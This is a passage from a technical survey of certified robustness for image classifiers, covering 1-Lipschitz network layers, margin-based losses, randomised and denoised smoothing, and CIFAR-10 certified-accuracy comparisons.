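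Rescaling the weights alone can lower the product of the layers' norms, which is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the incoming weights of each ReLU unit by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. On a small ReLU network trained on MNIST, this lowered the product from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method gave a bound of 17.9 but took nearly five minutes.

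Training minimises the loss plus μK, where K is the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It occasionally multiplies μ by K/L\*, where L\* is the target for K, so μ grows when K is above the target and shrinks when K is below it. The network also uses the pair (cos z, sin z) in place of each ReLU. Their slopes are −sin z and cos z, whose squares add up to 1, so the pair preserves the length of every small change in z.

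On MNIST, this combination reached the lowest training loss at seven of ten targets between 10 and 100, and a competing construction did better at the three tightest. With ReLUs and the same penalty, the loss was six times as high at the tightest target, but still lower than that of all four competing constructions at the three loosest. These differences may matter little for classification, since every method's test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% at every target.

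One can also constrain the tighter semidefinite bound during training. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, make this constraint convex with a change of variables, but solving time grows with the cube of the number of units. When they split the problem into separate layers to save time, the solution for each layer is its squared spectral norm, which gives the product bound again.

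### A map from free parameters

Because a penalty does not guarantee that the weights satisfy the constraint, many methods instead train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula that always gives a 1-Lipschitz layer. The simplest formula divides θ by its spectral norm. This scales every singular value by the same factor, so diag(10, 0.1) becomes diag(1, 0.01), which shrinks inputs along the second direction by a factor of 100.

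The table gives better formulas, where A = θ − θᵀ and D is the diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

| Method | Weights or layer | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
| Skew exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal if the series is complete |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | Norm at most 1 |
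| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Layer is 1-Lipschitz |

The Cayley formula works because A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Transposing I − A therefore gives I + A. These two matrices commute, so in the product WᵀW everything cancels and the identity remains. Suppose θ is a 2 by 2 matrix with 0.5 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the formula gives

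W = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6],

a rotation by about 53 degrees. Training can change the 0.5 to any other number and W will still be a rotation. The exponential of the same A is also a rotation, by 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees.

AOL, short for almost orthogonal layer, needs no matrix inverse. Take θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the entries of D are 2 and 3. Dividing the first column of θ by √2 and the second by √3 gives

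W = [0.71, 0.58; 0, 0.58],

whose singular values are 1 and 0.41. The norm can never exceed 1, because each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is at least as large as the other entries in its row combined, and a symmetric matrix of this kind has no negative eigenvalues. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, θᵀθ and D are equal and W is exactly orthogonal. The exponent matters. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, print the formula with D⁻¹, which would turn a single weight of 0.1 into 10.

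BRO stands for block reflector orthogonal. The formula reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For the single column (1, 2), it gives the reflection with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that θ must have fewer columns than rows. If θ is square and invertible, the formula returns −I whatever its entries are, so nothing can be learned. One BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it cannot represent the rotation above, although two reflections in a row can. BRO has the advantage of needing no iterative approximation. Some competing formulas need one, and with finitely many steps they can give layers whose Lipschitz constant is slightly above 1.

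SLL builds the activation into the layer. The residual blocks of earlier sections add a layer's output to its input, which can raise the constant to 2. SLL subtracts a carefully scaled term instead. Let a be the difference between two inputs, u = θᵀa the resulting change before the ReLUs, and v the change after them. The squared distance between the two outputs is

‖a − 2θD⁻¹v‖² = ‖a‖² − 4uᵀD⁻¹v + 4‖θD⁻¹v‖².

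By the AOL inequality, the last term is at most 4vᵀD⁻¹v. What remains is at most ‖a‖² minus four times the sum of vₖ(uₖ − vₖ)/Dₖ. Each vₖ lies between 0 and uₖ, so no term of this sum is negative, and the outputs are no further apart than the inputs. The same fact about ReLU underlies LipSDP. (The full method also gives D some trainable weights.)

Making each small kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, so several methods use the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, the transform turns a convolution with c channels into a separate c by c matrix for each frequency, and the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all these matrices are. These methods apply the Cayley or BRO formula to each matrix. This requires complex arithmetic and two Fourier transforms per layer, even after training. The skew exponential works directly on the kernel, but requires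 applying the convolution once for every term of the series.

### Updates that keep the weights orthogonal

The third approach leaves the weights as they are and changes the optimiser. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to an orthogonal matrix W. An ordinary step W − ηG generally destroys orthogonality. The optimiser can instead compute A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), which is skew-symmetric, and set

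W ← W exp(−ηA).

The exponential is orthogonal, so the new W is too. In two dimensions every update is a small rotation.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, so *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) approximates it with the first few terms of its series. This is accurate enough because large networks train with small steps. For a rotation by an angle a, stopping after the squared term stretches lengths by a fraction of about a⁴/8, which is roughly one part in a billion for a = 0.01 but 0.8% for a = 0.5. LipNeXt uses two to four terms depending on the size of the update, and the full exponential only for very large updates. Once per pass through the training data, it removes the accumulated error by setting all singular values back to 1.

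LipNeXt also adapts a common stabilising trick, which averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. A plain average of orthogonal matrices is not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 0.71 times its length. The optimiser therefore starts from the earlier weights and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then.

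This works for square matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt does without convolutions. It moves a sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, another sixteenth to the right, and likewise up and down, and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the operation only rearranges values and preserves all lengths. A complete block computes

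σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b),

where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, p encodes the position and σ is the activation. Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel and no information could pass between pixels. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing it lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shift with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is true when the image is large enough compared with the kernel. To preserve lengths, the kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several nonzero entries along a row, some shift would make only the last of them overlap the first, and the product of those two entries would not be zero. The published theorem omits the size condition, and its proof has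 a gap. On an image three pixels wide, for example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves lengths. The error does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, which require only that shifts preserve lengths.

### Activations that do not waste slope

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards every change in an inactive unit. If half the units are inactive and a gradient is spread evenly over all of them, each layer multiplies its length by √½, and after ten layers only 3% of that length is left. The scores change far more slowly than the bound of 1 allows, so the certified radius is much smaller than it could be.

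Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the length of every gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin because it returns the larger value and then the smaller.

The absolute value |x| shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. Suppose the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, which has norm 1. MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. If ReLUs replace MaxMin and the final weights are (1, 1)/√2, the network returns only |x|/2. Returning |x| would require larger weights and a product bound of 2.

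Taking absolute values directly also works, since the slope is always 1 or −1. LipNeXt does this for three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. MaxMin is equivalent to taking an absolute value between two rotations. Rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees gives their difference and their sum, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back then gives the larger and the smaller of the original values.

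### Which functions these networks can represent

Anil and colleagues proved that networks with these constraints that use GroupSort can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Their proof needs two properties. First, for any two points x and y, and any two values a and b with |a − b| no larger than the distance between the points, some network must take the value a at x and b at y. Second, if networks can represent two functions, they must also be able to represent the pointwise maximum and minimum of those functions, so that one can build complicated functions from simple ones. Sorting provides the maximum and minimum directly. Brau and colleagues caution that the result holds for the maximum norm and does not carry over to the Euclidean norm without further work.

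This might suggest that ReLU is unsuitable. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that it is sufficient in the right kind of layer. They use residual layers of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), close relatives of SLL. Suppose two units hold the values f and g. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer returns

f + ReLU(g − f) and g − ReLU(g − f),

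which are the maximum and the minimum. If f = 1 and g = 3, the outputs are 3 and 1. A residual ReLU layer can thus do exactly what MaxMin does, and the approximation result follows in the Euclidean norm.

The first theorem by Murari and colleagues is awkward to use because it puts no limit on the initial linear layer and excludes any network that is not 1-Lipschitz. Their second theorem uses norm-limited linear maps between the residual layers. Every layer then satisfies its own constraint, and the width can stay fixed while the depth grows. They also state an extension to several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes needs, although Brau and colleagues describe that case as unknown. None of these theorems establishes how large the network must be or whether gradient descent will find the right weights.

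### Why attention is left out

Attention, the central component of transformers, replaces each element of a sequence (a token) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, and products, like x², have no global Lipschitz constant.

For example, take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, c and −c, and let the weight of token j in the first output be proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). All three weights are then equal. A small increase in the first token moves weight from −c to c, and the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is (2c² + 1)/3. This slope is 67 for c = 10 and grows without limit as c increases. Pixel values have a fixed range, so attention has a finite constant on images, but the constant may be far too large to certify anything.

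Researchers have replaced the dot products in attention with negative squared distances or with a scaled cosine similarity. The squared distances give a finite Lipschitz constant, but it grows with sequence length. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses a spatial shift partly to borrow from the design of transformers without using attention.

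### Losses that create margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have certificates close to zero if its margins are small. Its margins cannot all be large, because if two images with different labels are a distance d apart, their margins add up to at most √2 d. The loss determines how training divides this total between them.

The most direct choice follows from the certificate. A perturbation of size ε can reduce the true class's lead over any other class by at most √2 Lε, so

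robust loss ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(Fⱼ − F_y + √2 Lε)), summed over the wrong classes j.

The right-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy loss after adding √2 Lε to every wrong score. The Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues minimises this loss. Stochastic gradient descent needs only one forward and one backward pass per example, with no search for a perturbation, because the added √2 Lε already accounts for the worst case. If L is computed from the weights instead of fixed at 1, training also tends to reduce L.

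Suppose the scores are 2.0 for the true class and 1.2 for its only rival, with L = 1 and ε = 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.37. Adding 0.28 to the rival's score raises the loss to 0.47, which is still below log 2, so the prediction is certified.

A more flexible version has an offset ξ and a temperature t:

t · cross-entropy of (F − ξe_y)/t,

where e_y is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting ξ from the true score has the same effect as adding it to all the others, and a typical choice is ξ = √2 Lε. The temperature determines which images training concentrates on. With two classes and no offset, the loss pulls on an image with lead m with a strength of 1/(1 + e^(m/t)). An image on the boundary always has a strength of 0.5. For a lead of 0.8, the strength is 0.31 at t = 1 but only 0.0003 at t = 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates on images near the boundary, which helps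 ordinary accuracy, while a high one also enlarges margins that are already comfortable.

GloRo, which Klas Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". This class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε, and training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the scores, including this one. In the example above, the extra class scores 1.48 at ε = 0.2, so the true class still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.6 the extra class scores 2.05, which is higher than the true class's score, so the prediction is not certified. A loss below log 2 still implies a certificate, but the loss is not always an upper bound on the robust loss, because the offset is applied only to the runner-up's score and an adversary may be able to raise the scores of many classes at once.

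The EMMA loss, from 2023, also adjusts the scores of the wrong classes, but recomputes the offsets for each image. Brau and colleagues explain that it requires a large radius only against the class that is close, instead of against all classes equally. LipNeXt trains with EMMA.

An older alternative subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy loss, which rewards every increase in every margin without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks cannot satisfy such a demand and should not spend their capacity on images that already have a large margin. Their logit annealing loss is

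−t (1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the true class after applying the offset and temperature. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.9 contributes 0.6% as much as one with p = 0.5. With plain cross-entropy it would contribute 15%. The extra factor lowers the loss, so it is no longer an upper bound on the robust loss, but the certificate does not depend on which loss was used in training.

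They tested the losses on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The margin reward made the radii much more uneven, as expected if it kept enlarging margins that were already large. Their theory is less convincing than the experiment. Their theorem says that a network from a restricted class cannot have a training margin loss far below its error rate on new data. This is a rearranged standard generalisation bound, and it does not show that the error rate must be high.

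### The constant as a setting

Fixing the Lipschitz constant L at 1 is a convention, since rescaling all the scores does not change any certified radius. The choice still matters during training because cross-entropy depends on the size of the scores. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 in the loss is the same as training with L = 10, and they treat L as the setting that controls the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L.

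| L | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 1.6 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 5.5 |

The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the network's confidence and its accuracy. At L = 1 the network's confidence is far below its accuracy, because its scores cannot differ enough. The network also fits the data so poorly that raising L to 4 improves both ordinary and certified accuracy. Above L = 4, ordinary accuracy rises slowly while certified accuracy falls sharply.

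The LiST method uses calibration to choose the network's Lipschitz constant L automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then replaces L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and L falls. On CIFAR-10, L always settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10, with a spread of less than 3%.

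Good calibration is useful, but this rule does not favour robustness. Among the fixed values in the table, certified accuracy was highest at L = 4, far below the value that LiST chose. With no offset in the loss, LiST reached 86.6% ordinary and 34.5% certified accuracy, although certified accuracy was only about 25% in another experiment in the same paper that appears to use the same setting. An offset of 3 lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy to 63.1%, while the calibration error stayed near 1 point. A user who wants larger certified radii therefore still has to choose the offset by hand.

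## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

*Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. It puts no constraint on the network, whereas the certificate of a 1-Lipschitz network depends on constraints in every layer.

The noise ν is Gaussian, drawn independently for each input value with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network f, called the base classifier, is most likely to assign to x + ν. In 2019, Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used inequalities from differential privacy to prove the first robustness guarantee for such a classifier, and certified predictions on ImageNet with it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed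 from the class probabilities under noise. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier may remain easy to fool.

### Why the vote changes slowly

Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns a particular class on a noisy copy of x. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and define q(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)). Φ⁻¹ maps 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 1.28 and 0.1 to −1.28. For any base classifier, q has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

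Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a short proof. Let h be 1 where the base classifier returns the class and 0 elsewhere. If x moves in a direction u of length 1, p changes at the rate

E[h(x + ν)(u·ν)] / σ².

For a given p, this rate is largest when h is 1 exactly where u·ν is highest, so the base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to u. The rate is then Φ′(q)/σ, where Φ′ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/Φ′(q), so by the chain rule q changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

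Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the top two classes. A perturbation δ lowers q for the top class by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raises it for any rival by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same for every perturbation of Euclidean size below

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the top class has probability 0.9, the runner-up has probability 0.1, and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If two other classes split the remaining 10% equally, the radius rises to 0.73.

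The transformation matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous. The probability p has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.40/σ (Salman and colleagues print twice this value). Using 0.40/σ directly would give a radius of 0.50 in the first example, and at most 0.63 even for a unanimous vote. With the transformation, the radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

If x lies at distance D from the boundary of a two-class linear classifier, the top class has probability Φ(D/σ), so the formula returns exactly D. Cohen and colleagues use such classifiers to prove that no larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities at x without further knowledge about the network. For any longer perturbation δ, some base classifier has the same two probabilities at x, but a different class wins the vote at x + δ.

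### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies, count how many return the candidate, and compute a lower bound p on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If p is at most ½, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate with radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

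The last step uses 1 − p as an upper bound on the probability of each other class. The second step must use fresh copies because the most frequent class in the first sample tends to be overrepresented there.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies return the candidate, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 1.26σ, close to the ideal 1.28σ. If 900 of 1,000 copies do, the radius falls to 1.11σ. Sampling also limits how large a radius can be. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million.

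In up to 0.1% of runs, the lower bound is too high and the certificate may be false. Hu and colleagues, who built LipNeXt, consider even this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses. They add that lowering it takes many more copies, but this is often too pessimistic. In the example with 90,000 votes, cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by less than 1%. When all copies agree, keeping the same radius at the lower rate takes twice as many copies, though no number of copies brings the failure rate to zero.

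A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. Their prediction procedure abstains when the top class is not clearly ahead, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the vote nearly even, so that the sampled classifier often abstains inside the certified radius, where the ideal smoothed classifier would still give the right answer.

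The vote must also count every copy. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network's confidence is low and compute each class's share of the votes from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can give a radius that is too large. In one example, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and only noisy values below −1 or above 1 are kept and labeled left or right. At x = −0.1, the left side has 57.6% of the remaining votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. When all copies are counted, the left and right sides have shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1.

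### Smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks compared

| | Randomised smoothing | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Any; only its predicted labels are needed | Special layers throughout |
| Passes per certificate | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 |
| Guarantee | Holds with a stated confidence | Deterministic |
| What limits the radius | Noise level, vote and number of copies | Margin |

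Smoothing suits large networks because its Lipschitz bound depends only on σ, not on the network's depth or weights. A larger σ allows larger certified radii, but the noise also hides more of the image. Brau and colleagues regard the amount of computation and the probabilistic guarantee as strong obstacles to practical use.

The number of input values, d, does not appear in the formula either. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, and noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical Euclidean length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. A network can still recognise the picture because the noise partly cancels across neighbouring pixels. For example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. Cohen and colleagues conclude that pictures with higher resolution tolerate more noise and so allow larger Euclidean radii. However, the Euclidean size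 of a fixed change to every pixel grows at the same rate as the radius, so the protection per pixel does not improve.

### The limit in the maximum norm

In the maximum norm, the radius of 0.64 covers changes of only 0.64/√d, or 0.0016, to each value in the 224 by 224 picture. This is less than half of one step in an 8-bit image. With Gaussian noise, the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger bound, because the perturbations that can be certified from them form exactly a Euclidean ball.

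Changing the shape of the noise does not remove this limit. Suppose the noise has an average squared size of s² per value, with any distribution. Choose a list v of signs, each 1 or −1. Averaged over all such lists, the expected square of v·ν is ds², so for at least one list it is no larger. Now consider a base classifier that returns class A at an input w if v·(w − x) is below dε/2, and class B otherwise. By Chebyshev's inequality, A wins at x with probability at least

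1 − 4s²/(dε²).

At x + εv, where every value has changed by ε, B wins with at least the same probability. A vote share no higher than that probability therefore cannot certify a maximum-norm radius of ε.

For the same picture and ε = 8/255, a 90% vote could be enough only if s were at least 1.9, almost twice the full range of a pixel value. The limit is less restrictive for small images and small changes. On CIFAR-10, a change of up to 2/255 per value corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the test images at that radius.

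### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network often misclassifies noisy pictures because it was not trained on them. Lecuyer, Cohen and their colleagues therefore trained their networks on pictures with Gaussian noise added.

Salman and colleagues went further and trained against an adversary who attacks the vote. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The adversary looks for the x′ within a fixed Euclidean distance of x that maximises

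−log E[F_y(x′ + ν)].

This is a robust loss for the smoothed classifier, with network probabilities in place of votes so that it has useful gradients. It takes the logarithm after averaging the probabilities, whereas earlier attacks had averaged −log F_y(x′ + ν), with little success. Suppose two noisy copies have true-class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the second to 0.01 raises the average of the logarithmic losses from 1.20 to 2.36, although that copy was already misclassified. The negative logarithm of the average probability rises only from 0.69 to 0.79, which better reflects the small effect on the vote.

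Each training step searches for x′ by running PGD on the network's average output over one to eight noise samples, which stay the same throughout the search. It then takes an ordinary stochastic gradient step on the noisy copies of x′. This minimises the average log loss over the copies, which is never below the log loss of the average output. The ImageNet experiments used a single noise sample, so the two losses were the same. The search can miss the worst x′, but the certificates remain valid because they come from sampling the finished classifier. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56%. Attacking the base network alone during training gave clearly worse certificates.

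### Removing the noise first

A second approach, denoised smoothing, keeps an existing classifier and puts a denoiser in front of it. The two together form a base classifier, so the proof does not change. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) as the denoiser and did not retrain either model.

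The only adjustment is to match the noise levels. A diffusion model takes an image of the form √α x + √(1 − α) ν, where ν has standard deviation 1 and α depends on the diffusion step. Multiplying a smoothed input by √α gives noise of variance ασ², which equals the required 1 − α at the step where α = 1/(1 + σ²). The model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the scale, so noise of standard deviation 0.5 on pixels between 0 and 1 becomes σ = 1, and α = ½.

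Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise over many steps. Carlini and colleagues remove it in a single step, and found that classifiers were more accurate on the resulting pictures than on those denoised in many steps. They suspect that further steps lose information because each adds fresh noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, a 2025 paper on the mismatch between denoised and clean pictures, also notes that errors accumulate over the steps.

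Later methods try to cut the computation or use the noise better. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to represent a picture the same way at different noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify noisy pictures in one pass. With 10,000 noisy copies, an ImageNet certificate took 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for their re-run of Carlini and colleagues' method. The new method also certified more pictures than the re-run, but the re-run used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues did, and the results Carlini and colleagues published at radii of 0.5 and 1.0 are still higher than the new method's.

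*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to repeated denoising, with 20 guided steps. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps the diffusion denoiser but chooses the noise level σ separately for each input. This complicates the proof, which compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the passes through the network on noisy inputs. It approximates the network's features near x by a linear function, derives an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and samples from that. This made certification up to 494 times as fast on small devices. The paper gives a theoretical argument for the certificates, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. If the class scores are flat around x but another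 class overtakes the top one a short distance away, the linear approximation can overstate the top class's share of the vote. A certificate for the true vote would also need a bound on this error.

### Noise as a source of smoothness

WRM's guarantee requires the penalty γ to exceed β, the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient, and the proven bounds on β for an MNIST network exceeded a million. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise with variance σ² gives a far smaller bound, even for ReLU networks. In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) prove that if the loss lies between 0 and M, the averaged loss has β ≤ 2M/σ².

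The best constant is about a quarter of this. Along a direction u, the curvature of the averaged loss is E[L(x + ν)(t² − 1)]/σ², where L is the original loss and t = u·ν/σ is a standard normal variable. The curvature is largest when L is M wherever |t| > 1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.48M/σ². Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it has to be capped. With a cap of M = 5 and σ = 0.5, β is at most 9.7. By the earlier calculation, an error guarantee could then cover root mean square moves of up to about 0.38, instead of 0.001.

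Applying the duality theorem to the averaged loss gives a valid distributional certificate. However, the inequality that Yang and colleagues print is false in general, because it measures transport cost after adding the noise and also subtracts the cost of the noise from the bound. For example, suppose the loss is always 1 and the data are Gaussian with the same variance as the noise. Placing every input at the centre and adding noise reproduces the data distribution, so the transport cost is zero. With squared distance as the cost, the printed bound is 1 + γ(ρ − dσ²), which is below the actual average loss of 1 for small budgets ρ.

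The deducted term does not depend on the weights, so their training method still applies. It resembles WRM, but each step of the search averages the gradient over several noisy copies. The quantity maximized over x is still an average over noise, so a computed certificate again needs an allowance for sampling error.

### Accuracy after a shift in the data

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify accuracy directly, without an inner search. Their classifier adds noise once and returns the base network's answer for that single copy. If an input moves a distance a, its probability of a correct answer changes by at most

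2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1,

the total variation distance between the two noise distributions. This function is concave, so if inputs move different distances, the average change is at most its value at the average distance. The bound therefore holds for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball whose transport cost is plain distance.

If σ = 0.5 and inputs move by 0.1 on average, accuracy can fall by at most 8 percentage points. Cranko and colleagues' bound gives nearly the same number if K is the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed accuracy, 0.40/σ. This constant depends only on σ, so there is no need to estimate one for the base network. Certifying the whole distribution takes roughly as many samples as certifying one image with ordinary smoothing.

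Noise can also be added to the parameters of an image transformation instead of to the pixels. To certify accuracy under colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue channels by random powers of two and measure distance in the exponents. A change of tint that alters every pixel can then count as small. The method requires that applying two shifts in a row has the same effect as applying one shift whose parameters are the sum of theirs.

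## Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

A certified accuracy refers to a particular dataset, norm and radius, and means little without all three. Researchers usually report it beside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, because a method can raise either one while lowering the other. The most common test is CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

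Small differences in certified accuracy may be due to sampling error. With 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 70% has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points either way, which is larger than some published improvements.

### Why results in different norms are not comparable

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Within a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), an adversary can change one value by 36/255 or every value by about 0.65/255. Within a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, the adversary can change each value by up to 2/255, and changing all of them by that amount gives a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 111/255. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a network with 73% certified accuracy in the Euclidean norm is not necessarily more robust than one with 65% in the maximum norm.

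Converting certificates from one norm to the other also makes for an unfair comparison. A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 111/255 to cover every change of up to 2/255 per value. The best Lipschitz network in the next table certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, so it certifies at most 55.8% at 111/255. Networks trained with interval bounds certify about 65% at 2/255 directly. The conversion works better for randomised smoothing, where Salman and colleagues used it to certify 68.2%.

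### Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues, who built LipNeXt, collected the following results for the Euclidean norm. LiResNet is a deep residual network trained with a penalty on its estimated Lipschitz constant. BRONet uses the BRO layers of Lai and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
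| Skew exponential (2021) | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL (2022) | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2023) | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
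| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without generated images, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose by 11.8 points in five years, and ordinary accuracy rose by 10.4 points. The ranking of these networks depends on the radius. At 108/255, AOL has higher certified accuracy than every later network in this group, though it labels only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

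AOL may not be the only exception. The earlier *Recipe* paper by Hu and colleagues lists SLL at 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% for the three radii. Both papers attribute their figures to the same original publication. If the higher figures are right, SLL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among networks trained without generated images.

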